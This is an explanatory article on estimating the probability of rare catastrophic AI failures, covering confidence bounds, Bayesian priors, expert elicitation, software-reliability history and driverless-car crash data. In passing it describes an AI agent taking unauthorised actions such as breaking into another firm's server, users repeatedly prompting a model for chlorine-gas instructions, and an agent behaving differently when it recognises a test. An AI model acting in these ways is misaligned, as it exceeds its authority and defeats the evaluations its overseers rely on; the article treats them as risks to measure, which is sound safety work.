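# Estimating the Probability of Rare Catastrophic AI Failures: Frequentist, Bayesian and Expert-Judgement Methods

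## What is being estimated, and what do the three kinds of method do?

The quantity being estimated is the probability that an AI system will do great harm in a way it has rarely or never done before. Developers need this estimate when they decide whether to release a system, and so do the authorities that oversee them. Frequentist methods start from counts of failures in tests or in use. Bayesian methods combine such counts with what an assessor believed beforehand. In expert-judgement methods, assessors ask knowledgeable people directly for a probability. Much of the theory predates modern AI and comes from engineers who had to vouch for the software in aircraft and nuclear plants.

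That tradition also supplies the basic vocabulary. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) use "failure" for a situation in which a system no longer performs its intended function, and "fault" for the cause. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems from acting against human intentions, defines a behaviour as "catastrophic" if it must never occur in the real world. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that suggests building a doomsday device. This strict definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss.

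Some of these failures can happen repeatedly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider users who try many ways to get a language model to explain how to make chlorine gas, and ask how likely it is that at least one attempt works. Similarly, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, can repeatedly take actions that nobody authorised, such as breaking into another organisation's server. Testers can stage thousands of situations in which such failures could occur and count the failures.

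Researchers cannot, however, run repeated trials of a general loss of control over AI, meaning outcomes in which people can no longer correct or shut down the AI systems around them. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about dangers to civilisation or human survival. They cite Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions cannot be tested by experiment more than once.

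### The failure rate

For failures that can repeat, the quantity to estimate is the failure rate, which is the probability that the system fails on one demand, or in one hour or year of operation. A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly, such as a query, a task, a mile of driving or a call to shut down a reactor.

Choosing the unit takes some judgement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, count failures per demand for a reactor's emergency shutdown, which acts only when something else has already gone wrong. For flight controls, they suggest a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour, because the danger is highest at take-off and landing. For an AI agent, the unit could be a task or a step within it. If each task takes a hundred steps, one failure in a million steps can mean one in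 10,000 tasks.

A conventional program does the same thing every time it receives the same input, but it still has a probability of failure because which inputs it will receive is uncertain. Littlewood and Strigini describe a program that starts with a finite number of faults, each of which causes a failure only under particular and often obscure combinations of events. Those combinations occur unpredictably in use, some often and some hardly ever. Language models add a second source of chance, because they usually draw their answers at random from many possible ones. Jones and colleagues found that a query the model nearly always refuses can still yield useful instructions if someone sends it often enough.

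All of this is part of the failure process, which covers what triggers failures, whether they are independent of one another, and whether their rate stays constant.

A failure rate also depends on the system's operational profile, which is the mix of inputs and conditions it meets in real use. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from site to site, and that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and use the result to predict how reliable it would be in another. Tests therefore have to include each kind of case as often as it occurs in real use. The catastrophe probabilities that the Alignment Research Center wants to estimate also depend on the inputs, because it defines them over a stated distribution. That distribution can be whatever a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) produces, and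 an estimate for those inputs does not apply to ordinary users.

Even very low failure rates matter because deployed language models handle so many queries. According to Jones and colleagues, they handle billions a day, while a typical evaluation set holds hundreds to thousands. If a model failed once in a million queries, it would fail about 1,000 times in a day of a billion queries, but an evaluation with 1,000 queries would have only about one chance in 1,000 of detecting the behaviour.

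Aviation has long worked with even smaller numbers. The usual requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and they do not find the requirement unreasonable.

### Two meanings of probability

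People use the word "probability" for a failure rate, which is a fact about a system in use whether or not anybody knows it. They also use it for how confident they are in a claim, including a claim about a failure rate. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought that much of the long quarrel over probability came from using one word for both ideas. They defined "frequency" as the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" as a numerical measure of a state of knowledge.

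They defined the second meaning by imagining a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence a person has in drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower while blindfolded. Someone who gives a horse that probability of winning tomorrow is expressing the same confidence, even though the race will happen only once.

Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, make the same distinction when they assess safety equipment. They call the uncertainty about whether a system will fail on a randomly selected demand aleatory. Like the uncertainty of a coin toss, it remains even when the exact odds are known. An assessor may also not know the odds, as with a slightly bent coin. They call this uncertainty epistemic, and it shrinks as tosses accumulate. One protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain had to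 fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. This requirement limited the failure rate, and any doubt about whether the system's roughly 100,000 lines of code met it was epistemic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists three main concepts of probability: physical chance, a person's degree of confidence, and the support that evidence lends to a claim regardless of who assesses it. The distinction between the last two matters when experts disagree. Kaplan and Garrick follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two people with the same information must assign the same probability, so if they disagree, at least one has made a mistake. More permissive Bayesians allow that both can be reasonable.

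The belief meaning of probability fits loss of control most naturally. If a probability is the share of actual cases in which something happened, a coin tossed once has a probability of heads of either zero or one. Richard von Mises, who developed a frequency theory of probability, accepted that kind of consequence and held that the phrase "probability of death" means nothing when it refers to a single person.

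One way round this is to imagine a population. Littlewood and Rushby do so for the probability that a very simple piece of safety software contains no faults. They imagine all the programs that comparable engineers might have written for the same problem, and ask what share would have been flawed. One could likewise imagine many histories in which people develop advanced AI, but the answer would depend on which histories are included. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a man's chance of living to 80, which differs depending on whether he is counted as a male, a non-smoker or both. Mortality records at least exist for each of those groups, but there are no records for histories of advanced AI.

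### What each family takes in and gives out

A frequentist method takes the number of demands, the number of failures among them, and an assumption about the failure process, usually that demands are independent and the failure rate is constant. For rare failures, the main output is a confidence bound. A 95% upper bound comes from a procedure that, if someone repeated the whole test many times, would give a limit at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. People often misread this as a 95% probability that the rate of this particular system lies below this particular limit. Littlewood and Strigini prefer Bayesian methods partly because a decision-maker wants a probability for the event itself. A frequentist can reply that a confidence bound doesn't require anyone to quantify what they believed before the test.

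A Bayesian method does require that. The prior is the probability distribution over the failure rate before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data at each possible value of the rate. The posterior is the distribution over the rate afterwards, and Bayes' theorem gives it:

posterior = prior × likelihood ÷ overall probability of the data

Suppose an assessor thinks a machine is equally likely to have a failure rate of one in 100 demands or one in 10,000. The machine then completes 100 independent demands without a failure. The probability of this record is about 37% at the higher rate and about 99% at the lower rate. The posterior is proportional to those two numbers, so the assessor's confidence in the lower rate rises from 50% to about 73%. A different starting belief, or prior, would have led to a different result from the same record, which is why the choice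 of prior matters so much when failures are rare.

Expert judgement draws on whatever a person knows, including theory, experience with similar systems, records of near misses, and acquaintance with the people who built the system. A formal procedure for obtaining this judgement is called an elicitation, and it produces a stated degree of belief. Because it doesn't require a count of the event, it can produce a figure for loss of control as readily as for a harmful answer, but the figure alone doesn't show how much knowledge it is based on.

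In practice the three kinds of method overlap. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) study an expert who makes a claim about a system's probability of failure on demand and says how confident they are in it. This is expert judgement, but it also partly describes a prior. Kaplan and Garrick combine several sources of evidence in an example about how often a power plant's turbine shuts down unexpectedly. General knowledge of the turbine's design and the record of similar plants go into the prior, and the plant's own record enters through the likelihood.

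When there is little data, the result depends more on expert judgement. Beard and colleagues point out that the exact prior hardly matters in most sciences, because researchers keep correcting it with new evidence, but that it matters disproportionately in the study of existential risk. Frequentist methods also require judgement, since someone has to decide whether the tests represent real use and whether the demands are independent. Researchers disagree about whether knowledge of the failure process should determine which kind of method to use.

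### A worked example

A company has an AI agent that reads documents, runs programs and uses outside services. The company defines a failure as any unauthorised action on an outside system, such as logging in to another firm's server without permission, and has decided that this must never happen. In testing, the agent completed 10,000 tasks without a failure. We assume that the tests were representative and that the testers would have noticed any failure. The company now wants to give the agent ten million real tasks, a thousand times as many as in testing.

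The person who must approve this wants to know the failure rate per task and the chance that all ten million tasks will pass without a failure. If each task fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failure in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Failure rate per task | Expected failures in ten million tasks | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 | 100 | practically zero |
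| One in a million | 10 | about 0.005% |
| One in ten million | 1 | about 37% |
| One in a billion | 0.01 | about 99% |

Nobody knows the rate, however, and a single best guess can mislead badly. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the agent fails once in a billion tasks and gives the remaining 10% to a rate of one in 100,000. The probability that the next task fails is then almost exactly one in a million. Yet the chance that all ten million tasks go well is about 89%, whereas an agent known to fail once in a million tasks would have almost no chance of this. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate the general point with a coin. A full distribution over the frequency of heads gives the probability of heads on the next toss, but the distribution can't be recovered from that probability. For the agent, most of the risk comes from the 10% assigned to the higher failure rate, and the person approving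 the release has to ask how far 10,000 clean tests can reduce that 10%.

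## What does a run of tests without a failure show?

An agent that fails on average once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 test tasks without a failure, so such a run is very weak evidence against that failure rate. Repeating the calculation for other rates shows which ones a run of 10,000 tasks without a failure can rule out.

| Failure rate per task | Chance of passing 10,000 tests | Expected failures in ten million real tasks |
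|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | about 0.005% | 10,000 |
| Three in 10,000 | about 5% | 3,000 |
| One in 10,000 | about 37% | 1,000 |
| One in 100,000 | about 90% | 100 |
| One in a million | about 99% | 10 |

A run of tests without a failure makes a failure rate of one in 1,000 very hard to believe, but it barely helps distinguish a rate of one in 100,000 from one in a million.

### The rule of three

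To get a confidence bound from such a record, a frequentist first decides how improbable the record must be before rejecting a failure rate. At 95% confidence, the frequentist rejects every rate at which a clean record would have had a probability below 5%. The bound is the rate at which that probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

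*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It slightly overestimates the bound when there are few tests. After ten clean tests, the exact bound is 26%, while the rule gives 30%. After 10,000, the two agree to within a fraction of a percent.

For the company's agent, the bound is 3 in 10,000. A failure rate that high would mean about 3,000 failures in the ten million planned tasks, so the test record can't rule out a deployment that goes badly wrong. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million would take about 30 million tests without a failure, three times the number of planned tasks. Even that might not be enough to approve the release, because an agent that fails once in ten million tasks on average has only a 37% chance of completing them all without a failure. For a 95% chance, the rate has to be no higher than about one in 200 million, and showing that would take about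 580 million tests without a failure.

The bound also depends on the confidence level. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the same formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. They note that 95% and 99% are the common levels, but that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components. At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/*n*, and at 50% it is about 0.7/*n*. The agent's 10,000 clean tests therefore give an upper bound of between 0.7 and 4.6 failures in 10,000, depending only on the confidence level chosen.

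The 95% applies to the procedure across all the agents tested, and the bound can be wrong far more often among the agents that pass. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 agents that each fail, on average, four times in 10,000 tasks. About 18 of them will complete 10,000 tests without a failure, and the laboratory will report an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 for each, which is too low. The other 982 will fail at least once, and their bounds will be above the true rate. The procedure therefore gives a correct bound for 98% of the agents but a false one for every agent that passes. To know how many of the agents that pass are safe, the laboratory would need to know what mixture of agents it tested, which is the kind of information a Bayesian puts into the prior.

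### If one failure turns up

The calculation also works when the testers have seen failures. They then look for the rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would have a probability of 5%. For one failure in *n* tests, the equation is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

and its solution is about 4.7/*n*. With two failures the bound is about 6.3/*n*, and with three about 7.8/*n*. A single failure in the company's 10,000 tests would thus raise the bound from 3 to 4.7 in 10,000, which is a surprisingly small change.

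More importantly, the failure rules out the possibility that the agent never fails, which a clean record would have left open. The best single estimate of the failure rate becomes one in 10,000, or about 1,000 failures in ten million tasks. If the company has decided that the behaviour must never happen, one failure is enough to reject the agent unless the developers can find the cause and remove it.

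If developers remove the fault that caused a failure, they can't simply delete the failure from the record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. The only way they see to gain confidence in the fix is to restart the count of failure-free tests and run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

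### What the record has to satisfy

A count of clean tests supports the bound only under certain conditions. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) lists several. The tests must have an operational profile identical to that in use, nobody may change the software during the test, the result applies only to the version and hardware tested, and the testers need an effective system to notice and record faults. The formula also requires each demand to have the same probability of failure, independently of the others.

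The bound can be most wrong when the tests don't match the operational profile. Suppose one kind of task makes up 1% of the agent's real work and never appeared in the tests. The agent could pass every test and still fail on all of these tasks. It would then fail 100,000 times in ten million tasks, over thirty times as often as the bound allows. Daniels and Tudor cite the European rocket Ariane 5, whose software had worked on Ariane 4, as a case where a small change in the operational profile led to a disaster.

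If testers notice only a fraction *d* of the failures, the bound weakens from 3/*n* to 3/(*dn*). After 10,000 tests with no observed failure, the bound is 6 in 10,000 if testers catch half of all unauthorised actions, and 30 in 10,000 if they catch a tenth. An agent may leave thousands of lines of logs per task, so testers could miss violations. The company would need to measure their detection rate, for instance by planting known violations in the logs.

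Tests that resemble each other provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests, and if an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results don't show how it will behave in real use. Updates are a more ordinary problem, because a company that releases a new version every month has to restart its count of failure-free tests each time or argue that the change could not have affected the behaviour being tested.

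### Can software have a failure probability?

Some engineers reject the calculation for conventional software. Daniels and Tudor give the reliability of such a program as either 1 or 0, because it always responds to the same circumstances in the same way. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers can't derive a failure rate from how carefully they developed a program.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (NASA, 1993), Butler and Finelli accept that a program is either correct or incorrect, but reply that chance enters through its inputs. Their model, like the rule of three, gives each input the same probability of causing an error.

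Daniels and Tudor know this reply, and they mainly criticise the words "the same probability". They describe a program with a counter that can hold numbers up to 65,535 and then returns to zero, which makes the output wrong. The program works 65,535 times in a row and is certain to fail on the next run. Another imagined program can't handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day.

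In both examples, though, the long-run failure rate stays within the bound. The faulty counter causes one failure in 65,536 runs, or about 1.5 in 100,000, which is below the upper bound of 4.6 in 100,000 that the rule of three would have given. The assessor would be wrong, however, to think that the next run was no more likely to fail than any other. The calendar fault is also dangerous because every copy of the program would fail on the same day. Daniels and Tudor also warn against treating a million copies that run for one hour each as equivalent to one copy that runs for a million hours. If the million copies all ran for an hour on an ordinary day, the bound would be three failures per million hours, but a program that fails once every leap year has a true rate nearly ten times as high.

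These examples therefore count against the assumption that demands are independent and have a constant failure rate, but not against the idea of a failure probability. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a simple safety switch that stores nothing between uses. By the same reasoning, the rule of three is better suited to an agent that starts every task fresh than to one that carries notes and passwords from one task to the next.

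Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements, backed by testing. Tudor's company develops a tool for such proofs. They also argue that the aviation standard works: in nearly 30 years, investigators have not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to software that failed to implement its requirements. But that record is itself a run without a failure, so its strength as evidence depends on the number of flights and on how closely future software resembles past software. It also leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, make the more general point that people who disagree about which engineering practices are best are disagreeing about how often accidents will follow, and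 that probabilities are a natural way to state that disagreement.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

The rule of three becomes impractical when the required failure rate is very low. Aviation requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and showing this by testing would take three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one computer or 340 years for a thousand of them.

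Butler and Finelli reach a similar result by calculating the expected wait for the first failure. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, so its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. One copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years. They add that test budgets for such equipment rarely cover more than ten copies.

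An AI agent is cheap to copy, so a developer can run many tests at once. If a test task takes ten minutes, 30 million tasks need about five million hours of running time, which 10,000 copies could complete in about three weeks. Testing cannot be sped up in the same way for a flight-control system that receives ten inputs a second. But by Butler and Finelli's figures, if a system received only one input a day and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test would shrink from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers also need time to decide whether each output was right.

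In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that judges the answers can be trusted. For the company's agent, 30 million realistic tasks and a reliable way to grade them may be harder to obtain than the computing time.

Developers might hope to do better by using the failures they find. They test a program until it fails, repair it, and repeat, and then use a statistical model to estimate the reliability of the latest version. The 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini contains an example from the testing of a command and control system. After every tenth failure, a model estimated the average time until the next one. A selection of the results shows how progress slowed:

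| Failures found so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Testing time ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. This is weak evidence because it comes from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern consistently in their other work. They explain that faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so developers remove them early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

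Butler and Finelli extended this kind of curve to the reliability that aircraft need. They used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers had removed faults from six programs one at a time. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six recorded stages of repair. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and assumed that the trend would continue. The developers would then have to remove 23 faults, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure. Across the six programs, this wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its details, because anyone who learns about a program only from its failures has to wait a very long time when failures are very rare.

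Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a team that built such a reliable system wouldn't know it had succeeded until the system had been in use for a very long time. They doubt that better statistics can help, since the problem is a lack of evidence. A Bayesian who starts without very strong beliefs reaches the same answer to within an order of magnitude. One solution is to design the wider system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate equipment had to provide the rest of the protection.

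Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit on what testing can show, of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In 2011 they denied having set one. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing is practical. The international safety standard IEC 61508 lists 300,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence for its strictest level of equipment that acts only on demand. By the rule of three, this shows a failure rate below one in 100,000. Such a test is quite feasible for a small program that runs in milliseconds.

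### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock, who worked at the research organisation RAND, used these calculations to estimate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. To show that driverless cars match the death rate, the rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of the study, Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles.

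That figure was a minimum, because it assumed that the cars caused no deaths during the test and that testers only had to show they were no worse than human drivers. To show that the cars are 20% safer than people, testers would have to distinguish between two similar death rates, both above zero. Kalra and Paddock estimate that an 80% chance of detecting this improvement would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet. Detecting the same improvement in reported injuries would require only 161 million miles.

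They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". Jones (2025) reproduces an exchange in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* in which Strigini agrees, provided that miles without an accident are the only evidence.

Ten years later, one company has nearly reached the distance for deaths. On 24 September 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, published results up to the end of June. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compared their crashes with those expected of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The published percentages and differences imply roughly these numbers:

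| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

These numbers support a strong claim about injuries. Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of about 0.029 per million miles, and the human rate is 0.21, about seven times that bound. The human rate includes only crashes reported to the police, so the true difference may be larger.

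Some independent evidence supports this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four markets, although Waymo's rate was higher in Austin. Waymo's later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they cover a longer period and a different type of crash.

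The claim applies to the roads and software that produced the data. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles, and its cities have no appreciable snowfall. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) made a similar point about an earlier edition of the results, noting that the cars stay on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo also pools the miles from successive versions of its software, so the bound describes an average over those versions, which could hide a fault in the newest release.

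Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths, and says that it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths between its cars and human drivers. At the national rate of 2013, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crash, the upper bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate, which would show only that the cars were probably no worse than people. With one fatal crash the bound would be about 1.7, and with three about 2.9. The comparison is rough, because the national rate counts deaths on all kinds of road, while Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes on city streets.

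Waymo instead relies on less severe crashes, which happen often enough to measure. It includes deaths in the category of serious injuries, because a technology that caused few serious injuries but many deaths would otherwise look safe. This approach still depends on the assumption that fewer injury crashes mean fewer fatal ones. Among human drivers there were about 70 reported injuries for every death, but a computer driver makes different mistakes, so its ratio may differ.

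Waymo's own figures show that the mix of crashes has changed. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, from the 404 expected of human drivers to 15, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88. These now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected. If rear-end crashes kill less often than collisions at intersections, deaths may have fallen even more than injuries. But a rare fault that could send a car into a crowd at speed would barely affect the injury count until it did so.

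## What does a prior add when no failure has been seen?

How much a clean test record changes an assessor's estimate depends on which failure rates the assessor thought possible beforehand. An assessor might be 90% confident that the agent fails once in a billion tasks and give the other 10% to a rate of one in 100,000. Ten thousand clean tests would hardly change this view, because an agent with the higher rate passes that many about 90% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the 10% falls only to about 9.1%, and the chance that all ten million real tasks go well rises from 89% to 90%. If the assessor had instead given the 10% to a rate of one in 1,000, the same tests would have cut it to about 0.0005%.

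### Updating a full prior

Most assessors would want to allow for every rate between 0 and 1, not just two. The usual tool is the beta distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its density at a failure rate *p* is proportional to

*p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹

and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The probability of *k* failures in *n* independent tests is proportional to *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two expressions only changes the exponents, so the posterior is again a beta distribution, with parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*. Its mean is

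(*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*)

The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier record of *a* + *b* tests with *a* failures. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) call these imagined tests a "pseudo-count" in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*. In their version of the formula, the new estimate is an average of the prior estimate and the observed frequency, weighted by the numbers of imagined and real tests.

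Three priors show how much this matters for the company's agent. The uniform prior (*a* = *b* = 1) treats all failure rates as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior (*a* = *b* = ½), a standard choice when statisticians want to assume little, puts more probability near 0 and 1. The informed prior (*a* = 1, *b* = 999,999) has a mean of one in a million and counts as much as a million tests.

| Prior | Mean failure rate before the tests | Mean after 10,000 clean tests | Rate that the agent is 95% likely to be below | Chance of no failure in ten million tasks |
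|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | one in 2 | one in 10,002 | 3 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Jeffreys | one in 2 | one in 20,002 | 1.9 in 10,000 | 3.2% |
| Informed | one in 1,000,000 | one in 1,010,000 | 3 in a million | 9.2% |

The uniform prior gives the same upper limit as the rule of three, but here the 95% is the probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below that limit. The tests barely change the informed prior. Its mean falls by 1%, and the chance of ten million clean tasks was already 9.1% before testing.

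An informed prior this strong also keeps the estimate low after a failure. If the agent had failed once in the 10,000 tests, the observed failure rate would be one in 10,000, but the posterior mean would be about one in 505,000. Someone who adopts this prior has in effect chosen the estimate before testing and needs good reasons for that choice.

Beta priors are popular largely because they make the arithmetic easy. Zhao, Robu and colleagues argue that choosing a prior for convenience is harmless only when there are many failures, because the data then outweigh the prior. They add that makers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, so the failure belongs to an obsolete version. The current version's record therefore nearly always shows no catastrophic failures, and standard Bayesian estimates from such records tend to be too optimistic.

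### The rule of succession

With the uniform prior, the chance that the next task succeeds after *n* successes in a row is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

This is a case of the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. He applied it to five thousand years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. Laplace added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. The rule applies to someone who knows only that both outcomes are possible, and most people know more than that about the sun or a piece of software.

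The chance of a longer run follows by multiplication. After *n* successes the next task succeeds with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the one after that with probability (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. Nearly everything cancels, and the chance of *m* further successes is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

When *m* equals *n*, this probability is almost exactly one half. Littlewood and Strigini derived the same result for systems that run continuously. After a failure-free run, such a system has even odds of running for the same length of time again without failure. After 10,000 clean tests, the agent has a 50% chance of completing another 10,000 tasks without failure, and about a 0.1% chance of completing ten million. The company would need ten million clean tests for even odds of completing ten million tasks, and 190 million for a 95% chance.

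The even odds come from the uniform prior. A Jeffreys prior gives about a 71% chance of another failure-free run of the same length, and beta priors with a smaller *a* give higher chances. Littlewood and Strigini looked for a prior that would represent complete ignorance. The natural candidate lets both parameters shrink towards zero, but when no failure has been seen, its posterior is not a proper probability distribution and yields no prediction. They used the uniform prior instead, and conceded that it was rather unrealistic.

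They also calculated what an observer would have to believe beforehand to reach a strong conclusion from a modest test. In their example, the observer sees a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. One prior that leads to this conclusion already puts that chance at 46% before the test, so the test adds four percentage points. A second such prior starts at 49.9%, so the test adds about 0.1 points.

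### If the agent may never fail

None of these beta priors allows for an agent that never fails. Each gives a probability of zero to a failure rate of exactly zero, so if the run of future tasks is long enough, a failure becomes practically certain. Yet some software has no fault of the relevant kind. Suppose an assessor gives this possibility, which engineers call fault-freeness, a probability of 50%. The chance that the agent completes all ten million tasks, given that it passed the tests, is then

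(0.5 + 0.5 × *A*)/(0.5 + 0.5 × *B*)

where *B* is the probability that a faulty agent passes the 10,000 tests, and *A* is the probability that it passes the tests and the ten million tasks as well.

If the assessor spreads the other 50% uniformly over all failure rates, *B* is one in 10,001, *A* is about one in ten million, and the chance of success is 99.99%. The same uniform prior by itself gave a 0.1% chance. The result is now near certainty because, under the uniform prior, a faulty agent has only about one chance in 10,000 of having a failure rate below one in 10,000, so it would almost certainly have failed during the tests.

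Nobody has argued for that assumption. A faulty agent might fail once in 1.3 million tasks. It would then pass the tests 99.2% of the time, but would have only about one chance in 2,000 of also completing the ten million tasks without failure. If the assessor places all of the other 50% at this rate, the probability of completing those tasks without failure is about 50.2%, and no other way of distributing it gives a lower figure. The result is close to 50% because the tests barely change the 50% belief that the agent is fault-free, and an agent with this failure rate is almost certain to fail in use.

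| Clean tests | Uniform prior | 50% fault-free, the rest uniform | 50% fault-free, the rest at its worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 99.99% | 50% |
| 1 million | 9% | over 99.99% | 60% |
| 10 million | 50% | over 99.99% | 83% |
| 100 million | 91% | over 99.99% | 97% |

The last column uses a different failure rate in each row, because the most damaging rate changes with the number of tests. It shows that believing the system may be fault-free can help even under the worst assumptions about the rest of the prior. With that belief, ten million clean tests give at least an 83% chance of ten million clean tasks, compared with about 50% under a uniform prior.

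Whether anyone can defend the 50% is a separate question. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues imagine an expert who says that a system's makers may have got it completely right, because it does something very simple, has a very simple design and has passed some formal checks. They think real experts would find this claim easier to make than the claim that a system is too complex to be perfect but fails extremely rarely.

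An agent built on a language model belongs with the complex systems. It draws its answers at random, so hardly any action has a probability of exactly zero. But the calculation doesn't need an exact zero. If the assessor is 50% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a billion, the worst case is still about 49.7%. The company could also put a small conventional program between the agent and the network to block every connection that isn't on an approved list. Engineers could then check that program for faults by ordinary methods.

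### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, and when no failure has occurred, the unjustified details may decide the result. Bishop and colleagues developed a way to avoid supplying them, now known as conservative Bayesian inference. It has four steps:

1. The assessor states only those prior beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this figure".
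2. The assessor considers every prior that is consistent with these beliefs. There are infinitely many.
3. Bayes' theorem is applied to each of them, using the same test record.
4. The assessor reports the worst result for the quantity that matters to the decision.

The third step is feasible because the worst prior usually puts all its probability on two or three failure rates. Mathematicians can prove this once for a whole class of problems, and the assessor then only has to find those rates.

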